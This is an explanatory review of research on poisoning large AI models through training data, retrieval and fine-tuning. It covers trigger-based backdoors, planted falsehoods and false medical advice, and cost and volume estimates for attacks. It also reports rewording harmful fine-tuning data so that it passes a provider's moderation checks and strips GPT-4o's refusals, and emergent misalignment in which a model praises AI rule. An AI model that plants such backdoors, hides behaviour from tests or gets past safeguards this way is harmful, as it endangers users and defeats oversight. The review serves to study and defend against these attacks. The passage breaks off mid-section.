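# Harms from poisoned large AI models, from worse answers to threats to public safety and social stability

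## What a poisoned model is and how bad data leads to harm

Data poisoning means deliberately placing false or crafted material where an artificial intelligence (AI) model will learn from it, so that the model later misbehaves. A poisoned model is one whose behaviour has changed as a result. The change may be trivial, such as a chatbot answering some questions with gibberish, or more serious, such as a false medical claim reaching patients or a program carrying out a hidden command on somebody's computer. The most serious question is whether poisoning could endanger public safety or unsettle a society.

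Poisoning is possible because developers of large language models (LLMs) rely on text that almost anyone can write. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that anyone can change an encyclopedia entry, post on a forum or fill a website with arbitrary text, and that developers increasingly collect such material without being able to vouch for it.

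### How a large model learns and looks things up

A large model is a neural network that developers train on very large amounts of text, images or other data and then reuse for many tasks. The models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. The network contains millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and training consists of adjusting them.

A language model is trained in two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text, mostly from the web, through the network and adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The resulting model has broad abilities but is awkward to use. In fine-tuning, the developer does a smaller round of training on selected examples to shape the model for a particular use, such as answering questions helpfully and refusing dangerous requests.

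Pretraining is easier for an outsider to reach than fine-tuning, because nobody can read trillions of words of web text, whereas companies often check their fine-tuning data by hand. Still, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning examples and that an attacker could join them, although researchers have studied the practicality of this route less.

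Many products add retrieval. When a user asks a question, the software searches the web or a collection of documents and gives the model both the question and the passages it finds. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, explains that retrieval lets a system use new knowledge without retraining. It also describes how a few general models now support a wide range of products, so a weakness in one model can affect many of them.

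### What counts as poisoning

Mirjalili (2025), in *What is AI poisoning?*, compares data poisoning to slipping a few rigged flashcards into a student's pile. When a matching question comes up in the exam, the student gives the wrong answer without realizing it is wrong. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for the corruption of training data that an honest developer then uses, while others also include attackers who train a corrupted model themselves and hand it over.

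In retrieval poisoning, the attacker plants false material in the web pages, documents or stored memory that a model consults while answering, without changing its training or weights. *ToxicRAG* (2026), a study of such attacks, makes the same distinction between poisoning retrieval and poisoning training. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with looked-up documents.) The attacker needs no access to the model's weights (*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026), but the attack works only if the search returns the planted text and the text then misleads the model.

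Readers usually cannot tell from an answer whether a falsehood came from a retrieved page or from pretraining, but the two require different repairs. Deleting a false page usually ends its effect on retrieval, unless the system has already copied the falsehood into its memory. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that planted content can persist across queries or sessions. A falsehood from pretraining is stored in the model's weights, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that removing it may require retraining the model from scratch.

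Models can also be polluted by accident, because they learn from a web full of honest mistakes and outdated advice. In an article from the hospital system NYU Langone, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann says that relying on unverified training data leaves models vulnerable to low-quality and sometimes inaccurate information. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their catalogue of attacks. Accidental and deliberate pollution may produce the same wrong answer, but an attacker can choose the subject and wording that will do the most damage.

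Someone with a copy of a model can also tamper with its weights directly and offer the altered version for download. Mirjalili describes PoisonGPT, a deliberately compromised model that imitated the work of a legitimate project, EleutherAI, to show how easily a corrupted model could spread falsehoods while appearing normal. Such demonstrations are good evidence of what a corrupted model can do, but they offer little evidence that an outsider could have corrupted it through data alone.

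Finally, an attacker may craft an input that fools an unpoisoned model. Vassilev and colleagues describe cases in which small changes to an image led vision systems to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Fendley and colleagues describe an early poisoning experiment in which researchers instead put digital stickers on stop signs in the training images, so that the finished model misread signs with the sticker. An attacker can fool an unpoisoned chatbot through prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model will read. *ToxicRAG* distinguishes this from retrieval poisoning because retrieval poisoning plants false statements rather than instructions, though the same web page may contain both.

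### Poison that affects everyone and poison that waits

Zhang and colleagues produced both basic forms of data poisoning. They pretrained models of roughly 600 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison, then fine-tuned them on clean data. One form, which they call belief manipulation, pushed models towards favouring one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson, or towards a factual error, such as the claim that California is larger than Texas. It needed no trigger, so any user who asked about the subject could get the biased or false answer.

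The other form is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when it meets a trigger, which can be a word, an image or a situation. Zhang and colleagues used special strings of text as triggers for three backdoors, intended to make a model produce gibberish, repeat private instructions or comply with harmful requests. If ordinary users never type the trigger, the attacker has to get it to the model another way, perhaps through a web page. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using folder names that contain a company's name as triggers. A routine request from an employee at that company could then set off the backdoor without any further action by the attacker.

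Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of tests in which the poisoned model did what the attacker wanted. They also measure how well the model performs when the trigger is absent. A competent attacker wants both numbers to be high, so a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests. It answers a tester's sample of questions normally unless the sample happens to include the trigger, and testers cannot try every possible string or situation.

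A poisoned model can look normal on standard tests. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on a set of general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. On a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks, the attacker's command appeared in 0.0% of outputs. Adding clean data does not always help. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples without the trigger eliminated misconduct on ordinary prompts, but it persisted on prompts with the trigger.

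Poison without a trigger is easier to catch only when its effects are broad. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attacks that degrade a model's overall performance usually show up in standard performance measures. Tests may miss a single falsehood the model has learned, because they can catch it only if one of their questions covers it. Mirjalili reports on a study in which models trained on medical misinformation became more likely to make harmful errors, yet scored as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks.

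### From planted text to damage

A model can misbehave without harming anyone. Harm occurs only if someone plants the material, a developer or search system takes it in, and the model's behaviour changes. A person or machine must then encounter the changed output, someone must rely on it, and damage must result. In an invented example, a heart medicine is safe at 10 milligrams a day, and an attacker wants a popular chatbot to recommend 100.

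The attacker starts by posting the false figure in comments under health articles. Many sites don't accept comments, and moderators will delete some of the comments on sites that do. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and detected comment sections on 3.4% of them. The attacker could also edit Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English edition with edits timed to appear in the copies that developers download.

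A posted comment may still never reach a model. The crawler has to save it, the software that extracts text from the page has to keep it, and the developer's quality filters have to let it through. Graf and colleagues treat these steps as a product of probabilities, each conditional on the step before:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text is captured) × P(page survives filtering)

The estimates from Graf and colleagues give each page a chance of 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%, of reaching the training set. An attacker who wanted to place 250 documents there, which Souly and colleagues found sufficient for one simple backdoor, would need to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach roughly that volume. Text in online adverts failed to get in because crawlers do not extract it. Some developers also have an AI system rewrite web text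 before training. That step removed nonsense strings but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims, so a plain sentence about a dose would probably be more likely to survive than a strange trigger. Graf and colleagues simulated the posting for ethical reasons and used one openly published set of filters, so the odds could be quite different with a commercial developer's filters.

Correct statements of the dose elsewhere in the training data can weaken the effect of the false one, and fine-tuning can weaken it further. Two studies found opposite trends with model size in how well poisoning survives fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, poison at 0.1% of the training text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.6 points after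 clean fine-tuning. In their smallest model, the increase fell less, from 18.6 points to 7.4. Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor and found that its success rate after fine-tuning rose from 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 92.7% in one with 4 billion. They counted a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

The two experiments used different poison, different fine-tuning and different ways of measuring the result, so their findings do not directly contradict each other. Neither is a reliable guide to how a much larger commercial model behaves. Whether the poisoning lasts seems to depend heavily on what the attacker plants. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the backdoor meant to unlock harmful requests did not survive fine-tuning, while the other attacks did.

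Even if the chatbot now recommends 100 milligrams, that answer reaches a user only if someone asks about this medicine and no check on outputs stops it. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) presents one such check, an algorithm that compares a model's statements with fixed relationships in a knowledge graph, a structured store of facts. If the attacker used a backdoor, the trigger must also appear.

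The next step toward harm is reliance on the false answer. The patient may catch the false dose by reading the leaflet in the box, or a pharmacist may query the prescription. These safeguards depend on a person checking the answer before it is acted on. They may disappear when the model runs as an agent, a program that takes actions such as editing files or running commands. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned output was itself a command that would fetch and run a program of the attacker's choosing, so it could do damage without anyone believing a false answer.

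Even a patient who takes the tablets may notice the symptoms early and recover. The severity of the harm depends on the drug, the patient and how quickly people respond, and the attacker controls none of these.

### Four levels of harm

The same false dose can do very different amounts of damage, depending on who uses the model and for what. Four levels are enough to sort the cases. This working scale is unofficial, and risk frameworks have their own categories.

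- Nuisance. The chatbot answers questions about the medicine with gibberish, and users look elsewhere.
- Loss to individuals. A patient follows the false advice and falls ill. Lost money and exposed private data belong here too.
- Danger to public safety. A hospital group builds the model into its prescribing software, and patients on many wards receive the wrong dose before anyone notices.
- Damage to social stability. News of the false doses spreads, nobody knows which other advice is wrong, and large numbers of people stop trusting the health service.

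Social stability here means public order, working institutions and shared trust. In Chinese official usage the term also covers political and ideological security, so a chatbot answer that contradicts the state's position can count as a threat even if no disorder follows. The levels of harm overlap, since individual harms such as overdoses become a public danger when there are enough of them.

### Which links the evidence can test

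Laboratory experiments provide the strongest evidence that poisoning changes a model's behaviour, because researchers control the training data and can compare the poisoned model with an otherwise identical clean one. But most of them, except the work of Graf and colleagues, assume that an attacker can plant poisoned data and that it will end up in the training set. No real patient relies on the output either, so an attack success rate of 90% does not mean a 90% chance of harm.

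Testers ask chatbots in public use about known falsehoods and count how often the chatbots repeat them. A repeated falsehood suggests that false material reached the chatbot and affected its answer, but the tester usually cannot tell whether it came through training or retrieval, or whether anyone planted it on purpose. Records of real incidents can show the whole chain from bad data to harm, but they include only what somebody noticed and reported, and the cause is often in doubt.

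Studies of users cover what happens after the model answers. Researchers show people wrong or slanted answers and measure whether they believe or act on them. Scenario analyses cover the last links in the chain at a scale that experiments cannot reproduce, such as a false alarm across a whole city. Researchers using this method have to assume that the earlier links hold, and the value of the analysis depends on how well they can defend those assumptions.

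## Laboratory experiments on degraded, false and medically dangerous answers

Making a chatbot produce nonsense is the mildest use of a backdoor. A user who gets random characters loses a little time but is unlikely to be misled. Researchers study this attack because it is easy to measure and shows how much poisoned data it takes to teach a model any hidden behaviour.

### Gibberish on command

The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* called a study by Souly and colleagues the largest of data poisoning to date when the results came out in October 2025. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight (a token is a word or a piece of one), which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half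 and twice as many tokens per weight. In each of these eight set-ups they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they ran each combination three times with different random seeds.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, which was a short made-up tag, and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random. If the attack worked, the finished model would write normally until the tag appeared and then produce gibberish.

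The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 100 means that a typical token had a probability of about 1%. Fluent prose scores low because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it, and random tokens score very high.

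Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and treated a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

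In this experiment, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage, which would make larger models safer because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues point to two effects that may offset each other: extra clean text dilutes the poison, but larger models learn from fewer examples. The attack's simplicity probably helped too, because ordinary text does not contain the made-up tag and so training on that text did not teach the models a different response to it.

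Clean training can still weaken a backdoor. In a second experiment, the same researchers took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, with a success rate close to 100%. When they continued training on clean text alone, the rate slowly fell. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few comparisons to explain why. Fine-tuning aimed at the behaviour worked much better. Training the model on German questions with English answers almost eliminated the backdoor.

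They did not test the gibberish backdoor after fine-tuning, but Zhang and colleagues had done so in 2024. After fine-tuning, their poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. The effect was still clear when poison made up 0.001% of the training text, or one token in 100,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that website owners might even want such a backdoor, since a trigger hidden on their pages would stop chatbots from using the text.

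### False facts that need no trigger

Falsehoods are harder to notice than gibberish, and an attacker can plant them without a trigger. To test this, Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 questions about each of 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts. For each pair, they used 40 questions in training and kept ten for testing, so that a model could not succeed just by memorising the wording. They counted the attack as successful on a question if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. After fine-tuning, the poisoned models consistently favoured the planted answers more than clean models did. When the researchers asked the largest poisoned model whether Texas has a greater area than California, its answer was no, with wrong areas for both states.

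Developers also update existing models with newer text, which gives attackers another opportunity to poison them. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) imitated such updates on models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. They trained the models on statements about 52 well-established facts and varied the share of statements that were false, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%. The models replaced one answer with another, often quite suddenly during training, without becoming noticeably more hesitant.

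Those percentages are shares of a small body of text about the targeted facts, not of all the model's training text, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used. They suggest that the effect of a falsehood depends on how much correct text about the same fact is in the training data. When nine statements in ten were correct, the model mostly still gave the correct answer.

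A model that has learned a falsehood may not act on it consistently. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models with up to 48 billion weights on false statements about capital cities, 1,000 for each targeted country. They also trained matching copies on the same text with the true capitals. In direct tests, the poisoned models preferred the false capital 95.8–100% of the time.

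The researchers then used the models in a game. A computer player with a fixed rule had to pick a country's capital from eight cards, using only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The poisoned models led the player to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the truthful copies did. The effect was small partly because the player's rule can correct one wrong answer in seven, but the falsehood was also weaker in single answers. On questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% for clean models.

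The poisoning also caused errors that a direct question would not reveal. With Gemma 2, a Google model, the player's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, although it chose the false capital only 10.3 percentage points more often. Retraining on the correct facts did not reliably undo the damage. In one set of runs, the corrected models again preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, yet the player chose correctly only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that had never been poisoned reached 88.4% after the same retraining. This result comes from three runs with one small model and may not generalize, but it is a reason to test a repaired model on more than the corrected fact.

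Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the posts asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most prompts did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 false answers contained the number 183, so a fact-checker searching for that figure would have missed the other eight.

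### False medical advice

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could plant false and potentially harmful medical statements. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers use to train models. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they chose 20 topics each in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications.

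Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a commercial chatbot model, to write fake articles that contradicted accepted medical guidance. They produced 5,000 articles per attacked topic and 50,000 per field, so they presumably attacked ten topics in each field and kept the other ten for comparison. Each batch of 50,000 cost less than $100.

The researchers then trained seven models with 1.3 billion weights each, one clean and six poisoned. Fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training tokens. TechSpot describes these percentages as shares of the text about the topics, but the paper's supplement shows that they were shares of all the training text, which is a much larger amount.

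To measure harm, the researchers had the models continue short openings, such as the name of a medicine followed by the word "risks". Reviewers read hundreds of the passages and judged whether they could harm a patient. Tian and Rizoiu describe this as a blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers did not know which model had produced each passage. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about the attacked topics and, TechSpot reports, about medical subjects the fake articles had not covered.

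The researchers next used vaccine misinformation to look for the smallest dose that would work. According to the news report *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, more than 10% of answers were wrong when false text made up 0.01% of the training data, and more than 7% were harmful at 0.001%. The lower dose was 2,000 articles, or one million tokens out of 100 billion. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as saying that this dose raised harmful content by 4.8%. If they meant percentage points, the clean model already produced harmful passages a little over 2% of the time.

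These rates would not necessarily apply to ordinary conversations. Several of the ten openings about vaccines mentioned risks, dangers or side effects, which made the kind of text the attackers had planted more likely. The models were also plain text generators that had not learned to follow instructions or decline requests. The comparison between poisoned and clean models is therefore more informative than the rates.

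TechSpot reports that the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. These were multiple-choice or yes-or-no tests, including 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams, so they did not measure the quality of free-form answers. Models this small may also do little better than guessing on hard exams, which would leave their scores little room to fall.

Three common remedies failed to reduce the harm significantly. Alber and colleagues prompted a poisoned model with 4 billion weights to follow evidence-based medicine, and separately gave it relevant abstracts from a database of 23 million medical papers. They also fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. They acknowledge that the first two remedies might work better on a model trained to follow instructions.

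The researchers' own remedy was to check a model's output against a knowledge graph with 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relationships. A second AI model, GPT-4, broke each passage into simple claims, such as that a certain drug treats a certain disease. The software then searched the graph for the closest match to each claim and flagged any claim the graph did not support. This method caught 91.9% of harmful passages.

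False alarms are a bigger problem than that figure suggests. About 80% of the passages the check flagged were harmful, and it classified 78% of all passages correctly. Together these numbers imply that around seven in ten test passages were harmful and that the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 7% of a chatbot's answers were harmful, roughly nine in ten alerts would be false.

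Alber and colleagues also estimated, but did not test, what it would take to attack a larger model. According to TechSpot, they calculated that poisoning LLaMA 2, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. The estimate assumes that the amount of poison must grow with the amount of training text. The findings of Souly and colleagues raise the possibility that less would be enough, but this may not hold for false claims about vaccines, which, unlike a made-up trigger, have to outweigh many true ones in the training text.

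Other medical experiments gave the attacker more access. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that researchers directly changed 1.1% of a model's weights and tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical facts. The model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023), apparently an earlier version of the work, gives the example of making a model complete "Aspirin is used to treat" with "cancer". In a model with 6 billion weights, the changes succeeded 99.7% of the time on the original wording and 95.0% on paraphrases. Like PoisonGPT, this is direct tampering with a copy of a model, not data poisoning.

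Hospitals and companies may also fine-tune a general model on their own patient records, and anyone who can alter those records can poison the model. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* tested this with real patient data on three tasks covering disease prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and found both openly available and proprietary models vulnerable. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a case study on breast cancer, points out that researchers often share trained models, which clinical researchers reuse to summarise notes or extract information from health records. A single corrupted model could therefore reach several institutions.

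### Where the 11.2% figure comes from

In August 2025 China's Ministry of State Security warned that polluted training data threatened AI safety. Citing unnamed research, the ministry said that as little as 0.01% false text can increase harmful outputs by 11.2% (Zou, 2025, *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*). Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese newspaper, printed the same figure and also reported a 7.2% increase at 0.001%.

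The two figures almost certainly come from the vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues. Both doses match, and the reported results of "over 10%" and "over 7%" fit the experiment's 11.2% and 7.2%. Neither Chinese account names its source, so this is an inference, but a coincidence at both doses is unlikely.

If the identification is right, the Chinese accounts misdescribe the 11.2% figure, which would be the share of passages that were harmful, not the increase caused by the poison. At the lower dose, the share was over 7%, but the increase over the clean model was 4.8 percentage points. Subtracting the clean model's share from 11.2% gives an increase of about 9 percentage points at the higher dose.

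The figure is also much narrower than the ministry's warning, because it describes only what small research models wrote about vaccines. It cannot be used to estimate how often a commercial model would produce false financial news or set off a panic, two of the dangers the ministry lists. Zou also quotes a professor, Zhang Xi, who cites a study in which 5,000 fabricated medical records raised misdiagnosis rates by 73%. The study is not named, so readers cannot tell which model it tested or what the 73% was a percentage of.

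### Would the poison survive real training?

In all the pretraining and updating experiments above, the researchers put the poison into the training text themselves. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, argue that most studies do not justify the assumption that an attacker could do the same. Large developers rarely disclose their training data, and they clean it thoroughly. He and colleagues cite Meta, which removes unsafe content and low-quality documents from the web text used to train its Llama models, and supervises the writing of the examples used for fine-tuning.

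He and colleagues also argue that an attacker who reaches one stage of training usually has no control over the later ones, which use different data and methods. Training on human preferences, for instance, may overwrite something that a model learned earlier from poisoned examples. They want researchers to test attacks under realistic conditions, but do not conclude that poisoning is harmless.

In a 2026 study of access and cleaning, Graf and colleagues estimated that about 0.13% of web pages could carry a planted comment into the training data. Filters discarded most pages with comments but did not single out the poisoned ones. Of the pages whose text the crawler captured, 5.5% survived filtering with planted comments and 7.2% with the original comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. False claims in plain English look much like other web text. The results are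 good evidence against the claim that cleaning makes attacks impractical, at least for developers who use similar filters.

Wikipedia now looks like a less effective route for poisoning training data. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of one large training collection through Wikipedia alone, because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the collection's text and an attacker might alter 6.5% of that. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents in a newer version of the collection. Altering 6.5% of those would affect about 0.004% of all documents. Shares of text and shares of documents are not strictly comparable, but the drop is large.

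He and colleagues also apply their argument to retrieval, since many organisations keep the documents their models retrieve in protected internal databases. That is a fair point about a hospital's private system, but it has little force for a chatbot that searches the open web.

The evidence is more mixed on whether later training removes the effects of poisoning. False beliefs and the gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and fine-tuning on correct medical answers did not significantly help in Alber and colleagues' experiments. But fine-tuning did weaken the preference that Graf and colleagues had planted, and it did so more in their larger models.

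Souly and colleagues almost eliminated their German-language backdoor, but they knew what it did and could choose training examples that countered it directly. A developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot do that. Safety training may come close in one case, because it teaches models to refuse harmful requests and so directly counters a backdoor that makes them comply. This could explain why that backdoor disappeared in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, though they suggest that their models were not capable enough to learn such a complicated response in the first place.

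He and colleagues are still right that none of these studies has carried an attack through every stage. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues only simulated posting comments, and they tested the effects on separate, small models. Each step looks feasible by itself, but the chance of completing all of them against a commercial developer is unknown.

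### From small models to leading ones

Nolan (2025) reported the study by Souly and colleagues under the headline *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI*, but the study did not test the largest models. Its largest model had 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which is no longer new, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 57 times as many. The 250 poisoned documents would make up roughly 0.000003% of that text.

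The number of poisoned documents needed stayed the same while the training text grew more than twentyfold, so there is good reason to doubt that size alone protects a model. There is less reason to expect the figure of 250 documents to hold for a leading model, because it comes from one very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues say that more complicated behaviours may need more data.

In their test closest to a commercial system, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time after a trigger, whether the data set contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. But 100 examples of the desired behaviour then cut the success rate to below 30%. These results are also weak evidence about poisoned pretraining data, because an attacker targeting fine-tuning data has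 to get into a much smaller and better-guarded set of examples.

Experiments on small models could overstate or understate the risk to larger ones. Leading developers put their models through longer and more varied training after pretraining than these researchers could, which may remove more of the poison. Zhang and colleagues also trained on only about 5% of the text in the full data set. But they found that their larger models were more vulnerable to a backdoor that leaks private instructions, so a more capable model might learn attacks that a small one cannot.

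Developers could answer part of the question by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and checking which ones remain at the end, as Zhang and colleagues propose.

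## Laboratory experiments on lost safeguards, insecure code, agents and machines

Gibberish and false facts cause harm through the people who read them. Poisoning can also change what a model agrees to do, what code it writes and what actions it takes through other software, and people may have less chance to intervene in these cases. Most experiments on these effects poison fine-tuning rather than pretraining. This is cheaper because researchers start from a finished model, and there is usually no later training that might weaken the effect.

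### Refusals and political slant

Further fine-tuning can undo a chatbot's training to refuse dangerous requests. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, measured how little harmful data this takes. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and four OpenAI models that customers can fine-tune only through the company's own service. They trained each model five times over on sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful.

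In the test of refusals, the other examples were harmless passages from books. After training, each model answered 50 harmful requests, and another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1. To score high, an answer had to comply with the request and be specific and convincing, because a model that agrees to help but gives useless instructions adds little danger.

All four OpenAI models learned a moderate to significant amount of harmful behaviour. OpenAI's automated checks detected it in GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and in GPT-4o mini, and blocked both models. Bowen and colleagues then reworded the harmful examples, and a training set in which they made up 2% of the data passed the checks. GPT-4o refused 94% of the harmful test requests before this training and 4% afterwards. One of the researchers thought of the method in a morning and carried it out that afternoon.

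The attacker in this experiment is an OpenAI customer, and the attack changes only that customer's version of GPT-4o. The people at risk are therefore those the customer might harm with it. To weaken everybody's version, an outsider would have to poison OpenAI's own training data, and a similar backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted during pretraining did not persist after fine-tuning.

An attacker who uses an open-weight model does not have to get past a company's checks. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) describes how the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested 21 popular open-weight models and defeated the safeguards of every one. The tests covered malicious tampering in general, so the result does not measure data poisoning, but it does mean that poisoning is only one of several ways to make an open model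 comply with any request.

Bowen and colleagues also tested a case with no attacker. A company might want a model to edit news articles even-handedly but collect too many articles from one political side. To imitate this, the researchers added up to 100 answers to questions about Joe Biden, written in the style of a Fox News commentator, to the training data. They then tested the models on 50 new questions about Biden. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for bias, and GPT-3.5 Turbo also became significantly biased. OpenAI's checks blocked the training of GPT-4o mini. All the test questions were about Biden, so we don't know from this experiment whether the slant spread to other political subjects.

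### Are larger models easier to poison?

The 24 open-weight models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights and came from eight families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2. This allowed Bowen and colleagues to compare small and large models of the same design. They fitted a regression of this form:

increase in score = family effect + poisoning-rate effect + β × log(number of weights)

A positive β means larger models learned more of the bad behaviour from the same data. After five passes, β was 0.063 for harmful requests, 0.040 for political slant and 0.024 for a code backdoor described below, though the last of these was not statistically significant. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher on harmful requests (0.063 × 2.3), on a scale from 0 to 1.

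In one family, Google's Gemma 2, the larger models were, by contrast, less affected. Bowen and colleagues suggest that Google's training may have made the larger versions more robust, or that the smallest version was unusually easy to poison. When they left Gemma 2 out, the trend became significant for all three behaviours. That stronger result deserves some caution, because they dropped the family after seeing that it did not fit the trend.

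The trend is likely because larger models learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues also suggested. This fits Graf and colleagues' finding that clean fine-tuning affected their largest model more, if larger models learn faster from whatever comes last. Bowen and colleagues trained their models on the poison last, which is realistic for a customer's fine-tuning but not for text planted on the web. They also point out that poison on the web could be orders of magnitude rarer than 0.5%, the lowest rate they tested.

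### Narrow training, wider misconduct

A model can also learn behavior that its training examples don't show. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed aims or gave advice that its developers would reject, such as praise for AI ruling over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

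Whether the model's hostility spread beyond code depended on what the training examples implied about the assistant. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, the model learned to write the same flawed code but did not become hostile elsewhere. Betley and colleagues chose their test questions partly because they drew out hostile answers, which were less common on a wider set of questions. Even so, a developer who found flawed code in a training set might expect flawed code from the model but not check its advice about money or relationships.

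A trait can spread even when the examples are harmless. *Homeopathic Learning* describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds, using only American bird names from 1838 that are no longer used. The model began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century.

Later researchers tried remedies such as mixing in harmless data or adding a round of training on good answers. These suppressed the misconduct on ordinary prompts, but it came back when a prompt resembled the original training examples. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could therefore wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

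### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In November 2026, *Homeopathic Learning* reported cases in which adding clean data strengthened the effect of poisoned data, contrary to the usual assumption that it dilutes it. The clearest case involved a harmless trait, answering in German. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to reply only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 replies that contained only numbers and used them to fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model.

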